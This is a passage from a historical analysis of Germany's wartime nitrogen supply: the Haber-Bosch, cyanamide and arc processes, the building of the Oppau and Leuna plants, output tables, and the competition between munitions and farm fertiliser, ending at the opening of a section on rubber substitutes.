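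### Why the plant depended on coal

For its early tests, BASF used hydrogen left over from making chlorine by electrolysis. It burned some of this hydrogen with air, which used up the oxygen and left nitrogen. A factory needed far more gas, and Bosch's team rejected every known way of making hydrogen as too expensive or too impure. They chose to start from water gas, which forms when steam passes over glowing coke:

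C + H₂O → CO + H₂

At first BASF separated the hydrogen by cooling the gas until the carbon monoxide turned liquid. Later it used another catalyst to make the carbon monoxide react with more steam, which produced additional hydrogen:

CO + H₂O → CO₂ + H₂

Washing the gas with water under pressure removed the carbon dioxide. About 2 percent carbon monoxide remained, enough to poison the iron catalyst, so BASF absorbed it in a copper solution. BASF also had to remove sulphur. The company obtained nitrogen by liquefying air and separating its components.

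The two equations show that each tonne of nitrogen requires 0.21 tonnes of hydrogen, and that making this hydrogen from coke and steam takes at least 0.64 tonnes of carbon. The plant used more than this because it also burned coke to keep the gas generators hot, and coal to raise steam and generate electricity. Hydrogen production was the most expensive part of the process.

Haber-Bosch let Germany replace an imported mineral with materials it had at home, but only if the plant could get enough coal and BASF could build the equipment.

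### The rival processes and their energy use

The Norwegian arc factories used a method devised by Kristian Birkeland and Samuel Eyde. A magnet spread an electric discharge into a disc of flame two metres across, and air blown through it came out containing 2 to 3 percent nitric oxide. The operators had to cool the gas very quickly to keep the nitric oxide from breaking down.

Most of the electricity went into heating air that did not react. At 3 percent nitric oxide, fixing one tonne of nitrogen means heating about 70 tonnes of air. Heating each tonne to around 3,000 °C, roughly the temperature of the flame, takes a little under 1,000 kWh, so the process uses something like 65,000 kWh per tonne of nitrogen.

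Cyanamide makers began by heating lime and coke in an electric furnace to produce calcium carbide. They ground up the carbide, packed it into an oven and passed pure nitrogen over it:

CaC₂ + N₂ → CaCN₂ + C

This second step gives off heat, so the carbide needs heating only to start it. It originally required at least 1,000 °C, but adding calcium chloride lowered this to 700–800 °C. Steam turns the calcium cyanamide (CaCN₂) into ammonia, the route that Hoechst used during the war:

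CaCN₂ + 3 H₂O → CaCO₃ + 2 NH₃

Fehr ranks Haber-Bosch lowest of the three processes in power consumption, with cyanamide using half as much as the arc process. Ekstrand gives the Haber-Bosch figure as 0.5 kWh per kilogram of ammonia, or about 600 kWh per tonne of nitrogen. That figure leaves out the coke used to make hydrogen. Each tonne of nitrogen requires at least 0.64 tonnes of carbon, which would release about 5,900 kWh if burned.

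| Process | Main inputs | Approximate energy per tonne of nitrogen | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electric arc | Air, water, electricity | 65,000 kWh | Calculated from the heat needed by the air |
| Cyanamide | Coke, lime, nitrogen, electricity | 33,000 kWh | Half the arc figure, following Fehr |
| Haber-Bosch | Coke, steam, air, electricity | At least 6,500 kWh | Ekstrand's power figure plus the minimum carbon |

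These figures are rough, and the one for Haber-Bosch is a theoretical minimum that a working plant would have far exceeded. The difference in electricity use is more certain, and it meant that BASF could build near its existing works on the Rhine instead of beside a waterfall. Three of the five German cyanamide factories opened before the war ran on electricity from brown coal, so Ekstrand went too far in calling Haber's process the only one that could do without cheap hydroelectric power.

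### Oppau in 1913

BASF began trial production at Ludwigshafen in 1911 with a capacity of about 30 kg of ammonia a day. Its plant at Oppau started up on 9 September 1913 at 20 tonnes a day, roughly 10,000 times the output of Le Rossignol's apparatus four years earlier. Output soon rose to 30 tonnes a day. BASF turned the ammonia into ammonium sulphate and sold it as fertiliser.

Oppau was still a minor supplier. Twenty tonnes of ammonia a day is about 6,000 t N a year, less than 3 percent of what Germany used in 1913. Its actual output that year was smaller, because even at 30 tonnes a day from the first day, it could have made only about 2,800 t N by the end of December. The newspaper figure of 4,000 t N for 1913 therefore looks too high.

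The process was also hard to keep running. BASF's first, small compressors ran for no more than half a day without stopping, and it took years to develop large ones that could run for six months. A stoppage in one part affected the whole plant, which then took hours to get back to normal.

Although the Haber-Bosch process used little energy, its ammonia was not yet cheap when war broke out. According to Fehr, the plant often needed repairs, and nitrogen in its fertiliser cost more to produce than nitrogen in cyanamide. Some gasworks and coke ovens could produce theirs for half as much. By 1920, according to Ekstrand, nitrate made by Haber's process cost almost the same as Norwegian arc nitrate and about 12 percent less than nitrate made from cyanamide.

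## From one small plant to half the national output: choosing and building capacity

When the war began, BASF had a working Haber-Bosch process and one plant, at Oppau, that could make about 6,000 tonnes of nitrogen a year. In 1918 the process supplied 94,000 tonnes, half of Germany's output. Fehr, in Vaupel's volume, sees the same pattern as with nitric acid, in which a peacetime invention was followed by innovation driven by the nitrate shortage.

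BASF had meant to expand even without the shortage, though. Travis (2015), in *The Synthetic Nitrogen Industry in World War I*, mentions a pre-war plan to raise Oppau's output to 130,000 tonnes of ammonium sulphate a year, or about 26,000 t N, by the end of 1915. In January 1916, after a year of state support, Oppau was making 80 tonnes of ammonia a day, or about 24,000 t N a year, which was roughly what BASF had planned before the war. Orders and money over the next three years raised output well beyond that.

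### Why officials first chose cyanamide

The electric arc had been ruled out, and coke ovens and gasworks were producing less ammonia than before the war, so only cyanamide and Haber-Bosch could raise Germany's supply of fixed nitrogen. According to BASF's company history page *1914*, the government gave ammonia production the highest priority by late 1914. But the plans officials drew up that winter relied more on cyanamide.

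The Prussian Ministry of Agriculture took the lead. In October 1914 its officials accepted that Haber-Bosch would be cheaper in the long run, but they expected new cyanamide factories to be faster and cheaper to build. This was reasonable. Germany had five cyanamide factories, and their equipment was much simpler than BASF's. The one at Trostberg in Bavaria was already turning cyanamide into ammonia and the ammonia into nitric acid. The only Haber-Bosch plant, BASF's, was barely a year old and often needed repairs. Farmers could also spread cyanamide directly on their fields, although many disliked it. The government held a competition for a machine to spread it, but a suitable one became available only at the end of 1915.

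In December 1914 BASF and the cyanamide works at Knapsack agreed with the Prussian state to expand with state loans. Bayerische Stickstoffwerke, which owned Trostberg, held out for a guarantee that the state would buy its product. The Reich Treasury, under Karl Helfferich, then took over the negotiations. In March 1915, over BASF's bitter opposition, it commissioned Bayerische Stickstoffwerke to build and run two state-owned factories, at Piesteritz on the Elbe and at Königshütte in Upper Silesia (now Chorzów, Poland). The plans also included expanding Trostberg and building a cyanamide plant at a carbide factory in Waldshut, on the upper Rhine.

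Fehr writes that the planners wanted to raise total cyanamide production from 10,000 to 86,000 t N a year and total Haber-Bosch production from 7,000 to 56,000.

BASF had good commercial reasons to object, because the state was paying for a rival's factories, which would compete for the same farmers after the war. The company had already told the public that cyanamide was little better than dark muck. Helfferich also proposed a state monopoly of the nitrogen trade to protect cyanamide sales. BASF and its allies fought the proposal in what Fehr describes as a propaganda war, and it failed in the Reichstag.

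Few of the people involved were neutral. Helfferich came from the board of Deutsche Bank, which had invested heavily in cyanamide. Haber, who promoted BASF's process inside the War Ministry, earned royalties on it. Even so, Travis considers the cyanamide orders sound for their time. Both state factories were making cyanamide by the end of 1915, only nine or ten months after they were ordered.

### Why policy turned in 1916

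The army needed ammonia to make nitric acid, which shifted the comparison in favour of the Haber-Bosch process. That process made ammonia directly, whereas cyanamide needed a further treatment with steam. In the spring of 1916, with shell consumption still rising, the War Ministry judged that BASF's Haber-Bosch process would supply ammonia faster and more cheaply, and chose it for a new plant of 30,000 t N a year.

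The Hindenburg Programme that August called for twice as much powder, and therefore far more nitrogen. It also brought on a coal and transport crisis when labour was already short. Making cyanamide took a lot of both coal and labour. Most of the factories drew their electricity from coal-fired power stations. Workers broke up the lime and coke with sledgehammers before loading the furnaces, and at first they also broke up the carbide and cyanamide by hand. Erich Ludendorff, who led the army with Paul von Hindenburg, concluded that Germany must not waste men or coal on cyanamide. In April 1917 the army's commission on powder and explosives called BASF's process unconditionally superior.

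The turn was less abrupt than these verdicts suggest. On 20 September 1916 Haber, Caro and officials from several ministries met in Berlin to discuss a shortfall of 6,000 tonnes a month. They concluded that no single process could cover it, and still considered tripling the capacity of Königshütte and building another cyanamide factory near Trostberg. Three months later responsibility for nitrogen had passed from the KRA to the army's weapons and munitions procurement office, which put military needs first and preferred Haber-Bosch. The state then provided no new money to expand cyanamide production.

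### Building Oppau and Leuna

BASF enlarged Oppau mainly by building more and larger converters. It widened their inner diameter from 500 mm to 800 mm, which made the cross-section about two and a half times as large. Manufacturers could not yet make a converter as tall as BASF wanted in one piece, so the company bolted two six-metre sections together. By September 1916 the plant had ten of these 12-metre converters and was making about 5,000 tonnes of ammonia a month, twice its January rate.

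Oppau was also within reach of French aircraft, which first bombed it on 27 May 1915. At the end of that year Bosch began lobbying for a second plant in central Germany. The site he got, at Leuna near Merseburg, was safe from air raids and had water, brown coal and gypsum nearby.

Helfferich wanted the state to control the new plant as it controlled Piesteritz and Königshütte, but BASF refused. Under the agreement of 10 April 1916, BASF agreed to pay for construction, while the Reich contributed subsidies and promised to buy the entire output. BASF thus kept the plant and its knowledge of how to run it, and the state took on the risk of having no use for the ammonia.

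State funding for Oppau grew quickly. The government first offered four million marks, then agreed to six million. American visitors in June 1919 heard that it had advanced more than 200 million. That figure is hearsay, and "advanced" suggests that much of it was loans. But Fehr points out that the nitrogen firms shed their wartime debts to the state during the inflation that followed, so a loan may have cost the public almost as much as a grant.

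Construction at Leuna began on 19 May 1916 under Carl Krauch of BASF. Coal shortages and an unusually cold winter delayed it, but on 28 April 1917 the first tank wagons of ammonia left for Ludwigshafen, where BASF turned the ammonia into nitric acid and ammonium nitrate. (Travis's lecture gives 27 April, but his book and Fehr both give the 28th.) BASF had needed just over eleven months, not much longer than Bayerische Stickstoffwerke took to build the state cyanamide factories. The difference was small because by 1916 BASF was repeating a plant it already knew how to run. In 1914, officials had expected cyanamide to be clearly quicker.

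Skilled staff came partly from the army. Harold Hartley, a British chemist and brigadier-general who inspected German factories in February 1919, reported that the army had released many chemists during the expansion of the ammonia and acid plants.

The planners kept raising Leuna's target. Fehr gives it as 30,000 t N a year at first, 130,000 under the Hindenburg Programme and 200,000 in 1918. In his lecture, Travis lists 36,000, 75,000, 160,000 and 240,000 tonnes. If these are tonnes of ammonia, which is 82% nitrogen by weight, his first, third and fourth figures roughly match Fehr's. Leuna reached neither the 130,000 nor the 200,000 t N target during the war. By 1923 it made 220,000 t N a year, with about 13,500 labourers and craftsmen.

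### What the plants produced

The table gives Fehr's yearly figures. The third row shows his totals minus Haber-Bosch and cyanamide, which leaves almost entirely ammonia from coal.

| Tonnes of nitrogen | 1915 | 1916 | 1917 | 1918 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haber-Bosch | 12,200 | 51,000 | 75,000 | 94,000 |
| Cyanamide | 14,700 | 34,000 | 36,600 | 35,600 |
| Coal and other sources | 69,300 | 68,200 | 56,800 | 54,100 |
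| Total | 96,200 | 153,200 | 168,400 | 183,700 |
| Haber-Bosch share | 13% | 33% | 45% | 51% |

Haber-Bosch overtook cyanamide as a source of nitrogen in 1916 and coal in 1917. Its output grew fastest in 1916, and all of that growth came from Oppau because Leuna had not yet shipped anything. That year Haber-Bosch reached 91 percent of the 56,000 t N target that planners had set for it in 1915. Cyanamide never exceeded 43 percent of its target. Its factories could not get enough coal, and officials gave them low priority in allocating it.

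Travis argues that Germany depended on the Haber-Bosch process to keep fighting only in the last eighteen months of the war, after Leuna opened, and not from 1915 onwards, as is commonly believed. He is clearly right about 1915, when coal supplied more than five times as much nitrogen as the process did. But Oppau already supplied a third of the total in 1916, and that share would have been very hard to replace.

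Travis also quotes two late-war figures that are comparable with Fehr's when converted to nitrogen, although they look far too high before conversion. One, from Hartley's report, is 650 imperial tons of synthetic ammonia a day, 250 from Oppau and 400 from Leuna. The other is nearly 600,000 tonnes of cyanamide a year, taken here as 20 percent nitrogen by weight.

| Process | Late-war figure | Nitrogen if sustained for a year | Output in 1918 | Output as a share |
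|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haber-Bosch | 650 tons of ammonia a day | 198,000 t | 94,000 t | 47% |
| Cyanamide | 600,000 tonnes a year | 120,000 t | 35,600 t | 30% |

Travis presents the cyanamide figure as output in his lecture, but in his book he calls it "production capacity, if not actual output" and breaks it down by factory: 175,000 tonnes at Piesteritz, 150,000 at Königshütte, 140,000 at Knapsack, 75,000 at Trostberg and 60,000 at Waldshut. These plants lacked coal, and on Fehr's figures, more than two-thirds of their capacity stood idle in 1918.

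Hartley's daily figure is either a peak rate or, for Leuna, probably a capacity. If Oppau had made 250 tons a day throughout 1918, it would have produced about 76,000 t N, leaving only 18,000 for Leuna, an average of about 60 tons of ammonia a day. That is far below Hartley's 400. A rate of 400 tons a day is about 148,000 tonnes a year, close to the 160,000-tonne expansion that Travis says was not in service at the Armistice.

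A third set of figures supports Fehr's. On 20 September 1916 Hindenburg's office put monthly ammonia production at 8,000 tonnes from coke ovens, 5,000 from Oppau and 4,700 from cyanamide. At that rate, Oppau would produce about 49,000 tonnes of nitrogen in a year, close to Fehr's 51,000 for 1916. Cyanamide would yield 46,000, well above his 34,000, but the new factories were still starting up early that year.

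### How long it took others to copy the process

The principle of the Haber-Bosch process was public, and the Allies had people who had worked with Haber. Setsuro Tamaru, a Japanese chemist who had spent seven years in Haber's group, escaped to England when war broke out and lectured on his ammonia measurements in Liverpool in November 1915. Harold Greenwood, who led the British government's research on the synthesis from 1916, had worked with Haber on a uranium catalyst. Yet by the Armistice the British team had made only small amounts in the laboratory, and no Allied country had an industrial plant in regular operation.

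Engineering was the hard part. BASF's patents did not give enough detail to build a converter, and British researchers could not make equipment that withstood the pressure and heat. Lord Moulton, who ran Britain's explosives supply, decided that the country's "scientific arrears of knowledge" were too great to rely on the process during the war. Le Rossignol, who had designed Haber's apparatus, could have helped, but he spent the war in Germany, first in internment and then in a lamp company's laboratories. British chemists did much better with ammonia oxidation and had considerable success by mid-1917.

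The United States tried both nitrogen processes. In 1917 the government had the General Chemical Company, which had studied high-pressure ammonia synthesis since 1913, build a modified Haber-Bosch plant at Sheffield, Alabama. The plant was partly complete by September 1918 but never became fully operational because of problems with the converters and the catalyst. At nearby Muscle Shoals, a subsidiary of American Cyanamid broke ground for a cyanamide plant on 3 February 1918 and started its carbide furnaces less than nine months later, on 26 October. The site employed 25,000 men. The plant's planned output of 110,000 tonnes of ammonium nitrate a year would have contained about 38,500 t N, slightly more than was in all the cyanamide Germany made in its best year. The comparison is uneven because American Cyanamid had years of experience with its process, but it supports the view of German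 officials in 1914 that cyanamide was the safer choice when capacity was needed quickly.

The Allies had failed to copy BASF's process by 1918, but they may have been capable of it. They needed synthetic ammonia less than Germany did, since they could still buy Chilean nitrate, and they began serious work only in 1916. BASF had taken four years and two months to go from Haber's demonstration to the opening of Oppau. At that pace, if Germany had entered the war with only Haber's laboratory apparatus, its first plant would have opened in October 1918.

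Even access to Oppau after the war did not bring the Allies quick results. French troops occupied the plant, and in November 1919 BASF agreed to give France technical help in return for a promise not to destroy it. The French state plant at Toulouse did not open until 1927, partly because of competition from a French process, and it used Italian technology. The British firm Brunner, Mond sent a group to examine Oppau for more than a month in 1919, but thieves sawed through the floor of a locked railway wagon and took the group's notes and drawings. In December 1920 the firm paid two Alsatian engineers, who said they had worked with the high-pressure equipment at Oppau and Leuna, for detailed drawings. It built an experimental plant in 1921 and began making ammonia at Billingham, in north-east England, in 1923, using equipment closely modelled on Leuna's.

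Others designed their own converters. The Italian chemist Luigi Casale made his first from the barrel of a battleship's gun and ran it at about 800 atmospheres, four times BASF's pressure. He had a pilot plant in 1919 and a converter making two tonnes a day in 1921, and by the end of 1924 fifteen factories were using his process. The engineer Giacomo Fauser also started with a cannon, in his garden at Novara, apparently without any of the information about BASF's process that other investigators had obtained. These rivals were eight to ten years behind Oppau. BASF still made 90 percent of the world's synthetic ammonia in 1928, but less than half in 1931.

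## The nitrogen balance: what the army gained and farming lost

Germany produced over 50% more fixed nitrogen in 1918 than in 1913, yet its farmers could get only about a third of the nitrogen fertiliser they needed. The army had priority. This therefore looks like a transferred shortage, in which a government relieves a shortage in one use by creating one in another. One way to check is to estimate how much nitrogen farmers could have had if the army had taken none.

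### How Germany divided its nitrogen

Fehr, in Vaupel's volume, puts Germany's pre-war need at about 225,000 tonnes of nitrogen a year. The blockade left at least 97,700 tonnes of this unmet, before any extra military demand. Military need was very small in 1913, but Fehr estimates it at 55,000 tonnes in 1915 and twice that in 1918.

For farming he uses figures from Friedrich Aereboe, an agricultural economist who in 1927 published a study of the war's effect on German farm output. Farms received 98,000 t N in the fertiliser year 1914/15, or 47 percent of what they needed, and 73,000 t N in 1915/16, or 35 percent. Both percentages imply a need of about 209,000 t N a year, which is close to the 210,000 tonnes that the League of Nations' *Agricultural Production in Continental Europe During the 1914-18 War* (1943) gives for the nitrogen in Germany's chemical fertilisers in 1913–14.

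The first two rows of the table are Fehr's figures. The other two come from subtracting military need from output and comparing the remainder with 209,000 t N.

| Tonnes of nitrogen | 1913 | 1914 | 1915 | 1916 | 1917 | 1918 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German output | 118,900 | 114,880 | 96,180 | 153,220 | 168,370 | 183,650 |
| Military need | – | – | 55,000 | 70,000 | 95,000 | 110,000 |
| Remainder | – | – | 41,180 | 83,220 | 73,370 | 73,650 |
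| Remainder as a share of farms' pre-war need | – | – | 20% | 40% | 35% | 35% |

The remainder is probably more than farmers received in 1917 and 1918, because they had to share it with mines and chemical firms. For 1915 it underestimates what they received, because explosives makers were still using up stocks of Chilean nitrate, which don't appear in German output. Aereboe's figure of 73,000 t N for 1915/16 is about 11,000 t above the average remainder for 1915 and 1916, and stocks and imports could explain the difference.

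If the army had taken nothing in 1918, farmers could have had up to 183,650 t N, or 88 percent of their pre-war need. Low output therefore accounts for about 25,000 t N of their shortfall and the army for 110,000, or four-fifths. By the same calculation, the army accounted for only a third of the shortfall in 1915. Farmers initially went short mainly because the blockade had stopped imports and German output was low, but by the end of the war the main cause was the army's use of nitrogen.

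The new ammonia plants didn't reverse this. Between 1916 and 1918 output rose by about 30,000 t N, but military need rose by 40,000 t N, so farmers had less nitrogen in 1918 than in 1916, even though the Leuna plant had opened in between.

These percentages probably understate the shortage on farms, because farmers needed more fertiliser than before the war to make up for lost imports of food and fodder. Fehr concludes that production never met more than two-thirds of Germany's total wartime need. His military figure for 1918 and the pre-war 225,000 t N add up to a need of 335,000 t N, of which German plants produced 55 percent.

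### Why output fell before it rose

Germany produced 19 percent less fixed nitrogen in 1915 than in 1913, although it was already enlarging its cyanamide and Haber-Bosch plants. Production from coal fell by between a quarter and a little over a third, to 69,300 t N, while the two newer processes together gained only 17,000 t N. The fall is given as a range because there are two estimates of production from coal in 1913. The newspaper breakdown that Travis uses puts it at 92,000 t N. Subtracting the newspaper's figure for the two newer processes, about 10,000 t N, from Fehr's total leaves about 109,000 t N.

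Ammonia was a by-product of making coke, and much of the coke went to blast furnaces. Ammonia output therefore depended indirectly on steel production, which fell during the war. Output of ammonia from coal kept falling until 1918.

Lower steel production also cost farmers phosphate. Basic slag, a by-product of steelmaking, had supplied over half of Germany's phosphate fertiliser before the war.

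### How far the harvests fell

The League of Nations compiled an index of German cereal production in which the average for 1909–13 is 100. It stood at 96.8 in 1914, 78.2 in 1915, 79.6 in 1916, 54.2 in 1917 and 63.4 in 1918.

Some of this decline may reflect misreporting. Before the war, Berlin pressed the officials who reported the crops to show an increase every year, and many of them knew only the better farms in their area. During the war, farmers who feared requisitioning had a reason to report less than they grew. Both errors exaggerate the fall, but nobody knows by how much.

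Taken at face value, the 1917 figures put Germany's grain harvest at little more than half the pre-war average of about 28 million tonnes a year. The area was 85.4 percent of the pre-war average and the yield per hectare was 63.4 percent. The smaller area accounts for about 4 million tonnes of the loss and the lower yields for about 9 million.

Nitrogen fertiliser affects yield per hectare more than the area planted. Suppose each kilogram of nitrogen added 20 kg of grain, a typical response for cereals at moderate doses. Farmers were about 136,000 t of nitrogen short in 1917, which would have reduced the harvest by 2.7 million tonnes of grain, a little under a third of the loss from lower yields. The army's 95,000 t of nitrogen, used as fertiliser, would have produced 1.9 million tonnes, about 7 percent of a pre-war harvest.

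This estimate is rough. Some of the nitrogen would have gone to potatoes and other crops, which makes the effect on grain smaller. But the estimate covers only one year's fertiliser, and poor crops in one year meant less fodder and manure for the next. Even if each kilogram of nitrogen had added twice as much grain, the lack of nitrogen fertiliser would explain less than half of the missing harvest.

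The timing also suggests that other causes mattered. The nitrogen left after military needs fell by 12 percent between 1916 and 1917, while the harvest fell by 32 percent. In 1918 the amount left hardly changed, but the harvest rose by 17 percent. Weather probably explains much of this difference.

### Labour, horses, manure and phosphate

*Food and Nutrition (Germany)*, a 2014 article in the encyclopedia 1914-1918-Online, attributes the fall in farm output to the army's "conscription of fixed nitrogen, draft horses and farm labor". The army took all three at once while the blockade cut supplies of phosphate and fodder, so no single comparison can isolate the effect of nitrogen, though several partial comparisons help.

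A shortage of labour was probably the main reason farmers sowed less land. The armed forces mobilised about 3.3 million of the 5.2 million men in German agriculture. By 1918 farms had 900,000 prisoners of war, who reportedly got little done. The government also kept nearly 300,000 Russian and Polish seasonal workers who were in the country when war broke out. Women could not fill part of the gap, as they did in Britain, because most German farm women already worked on the land.

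Horses were scarce too, but less so than men. Most districts in the warring countries lost 10 to 30 percent of their horses, and Bavaria lost more.

Regional differences within Germany support the link between labour and area. In the east, where large estates predominated, the area under cereals fell less than on the family farms of the west, but yields fell more. The League attributes this to estates coping better with the loss of workers but being more vulnerable to a shortage of certain fertilisers.

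Yields also fell furthest where they had been highest. The League grouped German and French districts by their 1913 cereal yield and averaged each group's decline by 1917. In this table, t/ha means tonnes of grain per hectare.

| Yield in 1913 | Country | Average fall in yield by 1917 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75–1.0 t/ha | France | 13% |
| 1.0–1.25 t/ha | France | 20% |
| 1.25–1.5 t/ha | France | 24% |
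| 1.5–2.0 t/ha | France | 32% |
| 1.5–1.75 t/ha | Germany | 25% |
| 1.75–2.0 t/ha | Germany | 35% |
| 2.0–2.25 t/ha | Germany | 40% |
| 2.25–2.5 t/ha | Germany | 43% |

Cereal yields fell by 37 percent in Germany and 22 percent in uninvaded France, which could still import Chilean nitrate. Much of this difference may reflect Germany's more intensive farming rather than the blockade. High yields depended on heavy use of fertiliser and labour, so one would expect them to fall further when both were short. Where the two countries' yields had been similar before the war, they fell by similar amounts.

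French farmers also lost nitrogen to their army. According to Bastias Saavedra, makers of powder and explosives used only a fifth of Chile's nitrate exports before 1914, but military uses took almost four-fifths during the war. Nitrogen was therefore diverted from farms to explosives outside the blockade as well. But the quantities there were much larger. Chile exported almost 3 million tonnes of nitrate in 1916, and four-fifths of that contains about 370,000 t N, more than five times what the German army needed that year.

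The neutral countries of northern and central Europe are a useful comparison because they hadn't sent their men to war. In Denmark, the Netherlands, Norway, Sweden and Switzerland combined, the area under cereals in 1917 was 6 percent below the pre-war average, but yields were 20 percent below it. Bad weather and lost imports of fertiliser and fodder can therefore reduce yields a great deal without large losses of labour. If these did as much damage in Germany, they would explain over half of the fall in its yields.

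Much of that damage may have come from having less manure. In 1913–14 German farmers applied 600,000 t N in animal manure, nearly three times as much as in chemical fertilisers. Crops could not use all of it, because some nitrogen escapes from manure into the air or drains away. Still, a one-tenth drop in manure nitrogen would have been 60,000 t, not far below everything that remained after military needs in 1917.

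Part of this nitrogen had come from imported fodder. Fehr (2009), in *Die „Stickstofffrage“ in der deutschen Kriegswirtschaft des Ersten Weltkriegs*, discusses these "hidden" imports separately from fertiliser. Germany imported roughly six million tonnes of fodder each year. If all of it had been barley, which is a little under 2 percent nitrogen, it would have contained about 110,000 t N, close to the 116,000 t N in the Chilean nitrate that Germany used in 1913. Animals pass most of this nitrogen into their manure, so when the fodder stopped coming, German farms lost an important source of nitrogen that the figures for chemical output leave out.

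Cattle numbers fell by less than a tenth in most of Germany, but underfed cattle produce less manure. On the north-west coast, where farmers had fattened pigs on imported barley and maize, the number of pigs in 1919 was about 30 percent of the pre-war level.

Phosphate was the other serious loss. Germany's supply, measured as phosphoric oxide, fell from 536,000 tonnes in 1913 to 285,000 in 1916 and 214,000 in 1918, because imports of phosphate rock had stopped and steelworks were producing less slag. Manure could make up for less of this loss than of the loss of nitrogen fertiliser, since chemical fertilisers had provided two-thirds of the phosphate farmers applied but only a quarter of the nitrogen. Potash, the third main plant nutrient, was plentiful because Germany mined nearly all the world's supply and could now export less of it.

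Postwar evidence suggests that phosphate mattered at least as much as nitrogen. Nitrogen became relatively plentiful in Europe once armies stopped taking it, yet German cereal production in 1920 was still only 60 percent of the pre-war average. The League notes that Germany was the only country with a marked shortage of phosphorus in the years after the war, and the only one in north-western Europe whose yields hadn't recovered by 1928. But inflation and a shortage of capital may also have held back German farming, as may the coal shortages and strikes that disrupted the country's nitrogen industry.

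The League ranks these causes somewhat inconsistently. It calls labour shortages the most important cause of the fall in production, but attributes the fall in yields mainly to the breakdown of the fertiliser trade. Its summary blames the lower yields on shortages of both labour and fertilisers, "especially phosphates and natural manure". The German figures fit the summary best. The army's use of nitrogen did real harm to the harvest, but probably less than its use of men and the blockade of phosphate and fodder combined.

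### Could Germany have fought on without Haber-Bosch?

Bastias Saavedra cites the historian Gerd Hardach as arguing that, without synthetic nitrogen, Germany would have run short of munitions and lost the war by 1915. In other versions of this claim, the Haber-Bosch process in particular prevented defeat, or the date is 1916. A simple test is to subtract Haber-Bosch output from the total nitrogen supply and see whether the rest would have met the army's need.

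| Tonnes of nitrogen | 1915 | 1916 | 1917 | 1918 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total output | 96,180 | 153,220 | 168,370 | 183,650 |
| Haber-Bosch output | 12,200 | 51,000 | 75,000 | 94,000 |
| Output without Haber-Bosch | 83,980 | 102,220 | 93,370 | 89,650 |
| Military need | 55,000 | 70,000 | 95,000 | 110,000 |
| Surplus or deficit | +28,980 | +32,220 | −1,630 | −20,350 |

On these figures, Germany would not have run out of nitrogen for explosives in 1915 or 1916. The army would have been 2 percent short in 1917 and 19 percent short in 1918. Travis notes that munitions makers relied heavily on cyanamide in 1915.

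The broader claim about synthetic nitrogen holds up only slightly better. Without synthetic ammonia or cyanamide, coal and minor sources would still have provided 69,300 tonnes of nitrogen in 1915, well above military need, and 68,200 tonnes in 1916, just under it.

Without the plants that oxidized ammonia to nitric acid, the army would have run short of explosives soon after the Chilean nitrate ran out at the end of 1915, no matter how much ammonia Germany had. The claim is therefore roughly right about oxidation, though its date is a little early, and wrong about Haber-Bosch. The two processes are easy to confuse because BASF ran both at Oppau, but Hoechst, the largest acid producer, got much of its ammonia from cyanamide.

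Because the army had first claim on nitrogen, losing Haber-Bosch would have hurt farmers first. In 1916 they and other civilian users would have shared 32,000 t N instead of 83,000, and in 1917 and 1918 they would have had none. Much of the ammonia from Oppau and Leuna went into explosives, but this freed other nitrogen for farming.

It is hard to believe that any government would have left farms with no nitrogen fertiliser for two years. If officials had given farmers 73,000 tonnes of nitrogen a year, as in 1915/16, the army would have received only 29,000 tonnes in 1916, about 42 percent of its need, and 17,000 in 1918. The munitions crisis would then have come in 1916.

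Officials would probably have chosen the army, at least for a time, since they had already let the farms' share fall from 47 to 35 percent in a single year. Farms without chemical nitrogen would still have had manure. At 20 kg of grain per kilogram of nitrogen, losing the last 73,000 t N would have reduced the harvest by about 1.5 million tonnes of grain, a tenth of the 1917 total. That loss would have been severe for a country that was already hungry. The nitrogen figures can't show whether Germany would have gone on fighting after it.

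Germany could also have made more cyanamide, since over two-thirds of its capacity probably stood idle in 1918 for lack of coal and official priority. Raising output from 35,600 t N to 56,000, still under half of capacity, would have covered the army's deficit of roughly 20,000 t N that year. Without Haber-Bosch, officials would have had good reason to give cyanamide the coal and men that went to Oppau and Leuna, and to build more cyanamide factories in 1916. Cyanamide would have been a more expensive source of nitrogen, and the coal crisis would have limited production, but the deficit looks manageable.

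The calculation also omits imports and stocks. Stocks of Chilean nitrate matter mainly for 1915. Small imports continued throughout the war because Germany could still trade with its neutral neighbours. It bought nitrate from Norway, and Fehr also examines Swiss deliveries of nitric acid, cyanamide and ammonia. The deficit of 1,630 t N in 1917 is little more than a third of the nitrogen in Germany's imports of Norwegian nitrate in 1913, so modest purchases could have covered it. Switzerland also sold Germany calcium carbide, but any cyanamide that German factories made from it should already be in the output figures.

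Other corrections reduce the nitrogen available for explosives. Explosives makers could not have used all the nitrogen from coal and cyanamide, because the ammonia first had to be collected from scattered coke ovens and gasworks, and the cyanamide treated with steam. Ammonia oxidation also lost a few percent of the nitrogen. A loss of 3 percent would widen the 1917 deficit to over 4,000 t N, but the 1916 surplus is large enough to absorb such losses.

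Finally, military need was not fixed. Fehr's figures for it are estimates, and they rise partly because the Hindenburg Programme set out to double powder production when Germany was already expanding its Haber-Bosch plants. If the army had expected less nitrogen, it would probably have planned to fire fewer shells. The 89,650 t N available without Haber-Bosch in 1918 would still have been 28 percent more than the army needed in 1916, the year of Verdun and the Somme.

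## Rubber: a substitute of poor quality

Nobody could make natural rubber artificially, and the synthetic rubber that Bayer produced during the war was a different material, worse in most respects. Ammonia from Oppau, by contrast, was the same substance as ammonia from a coke oven, so its users did not have to question its quality.

Whether an inferior material counts as a substitute depends on the definition used. *Synthetic Rubbers* (Wood, 1940), a review for the US National Bureau of Standards, reports that around 1910 "synthetic rubber" meant a product chemically and physically identical to natural rubber. No one managed to make it, and by 1940 most people used the term for any synthetic material with similar physical properties. Wood's own definition requires the material to stretch by at least 300 percent and then spring back.

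Even that is too general for wartime Germany, because a tyre has to be elastic and a battery case does not. Two of the five questions about any replacement therefore need separate answers for each use: whether it does the same job, and whether its quality is acceptable.

### The loss of natural rubber

German manufacturers used rubber for tyres, waterproof cloth, balloons, cable insulation, shoes, battery cases and gas masks. The figures in the table come from *Substitutes for Natural Rubber in the First World War* (Morris, 2021), a chapter of Vaupel's volume. "Seizures" are rubber that Germany took from occupied territory and captured ships.

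| Period | Imports of raw rubber (tonnes) | Seizures (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| 1913 | 16,525 | – |
| August–December 1914 | 2,583 | 219 |
| 1915 | 260 | 657 |
| 1916 | 668 | 37 |
| 1917 | 25 in all | – |
| 1918 | 2 | 222 |

From 1915 to 1918 Germany obtained about 1,870 tonnes, which would have lasted some six weeks at the 1913 rate.

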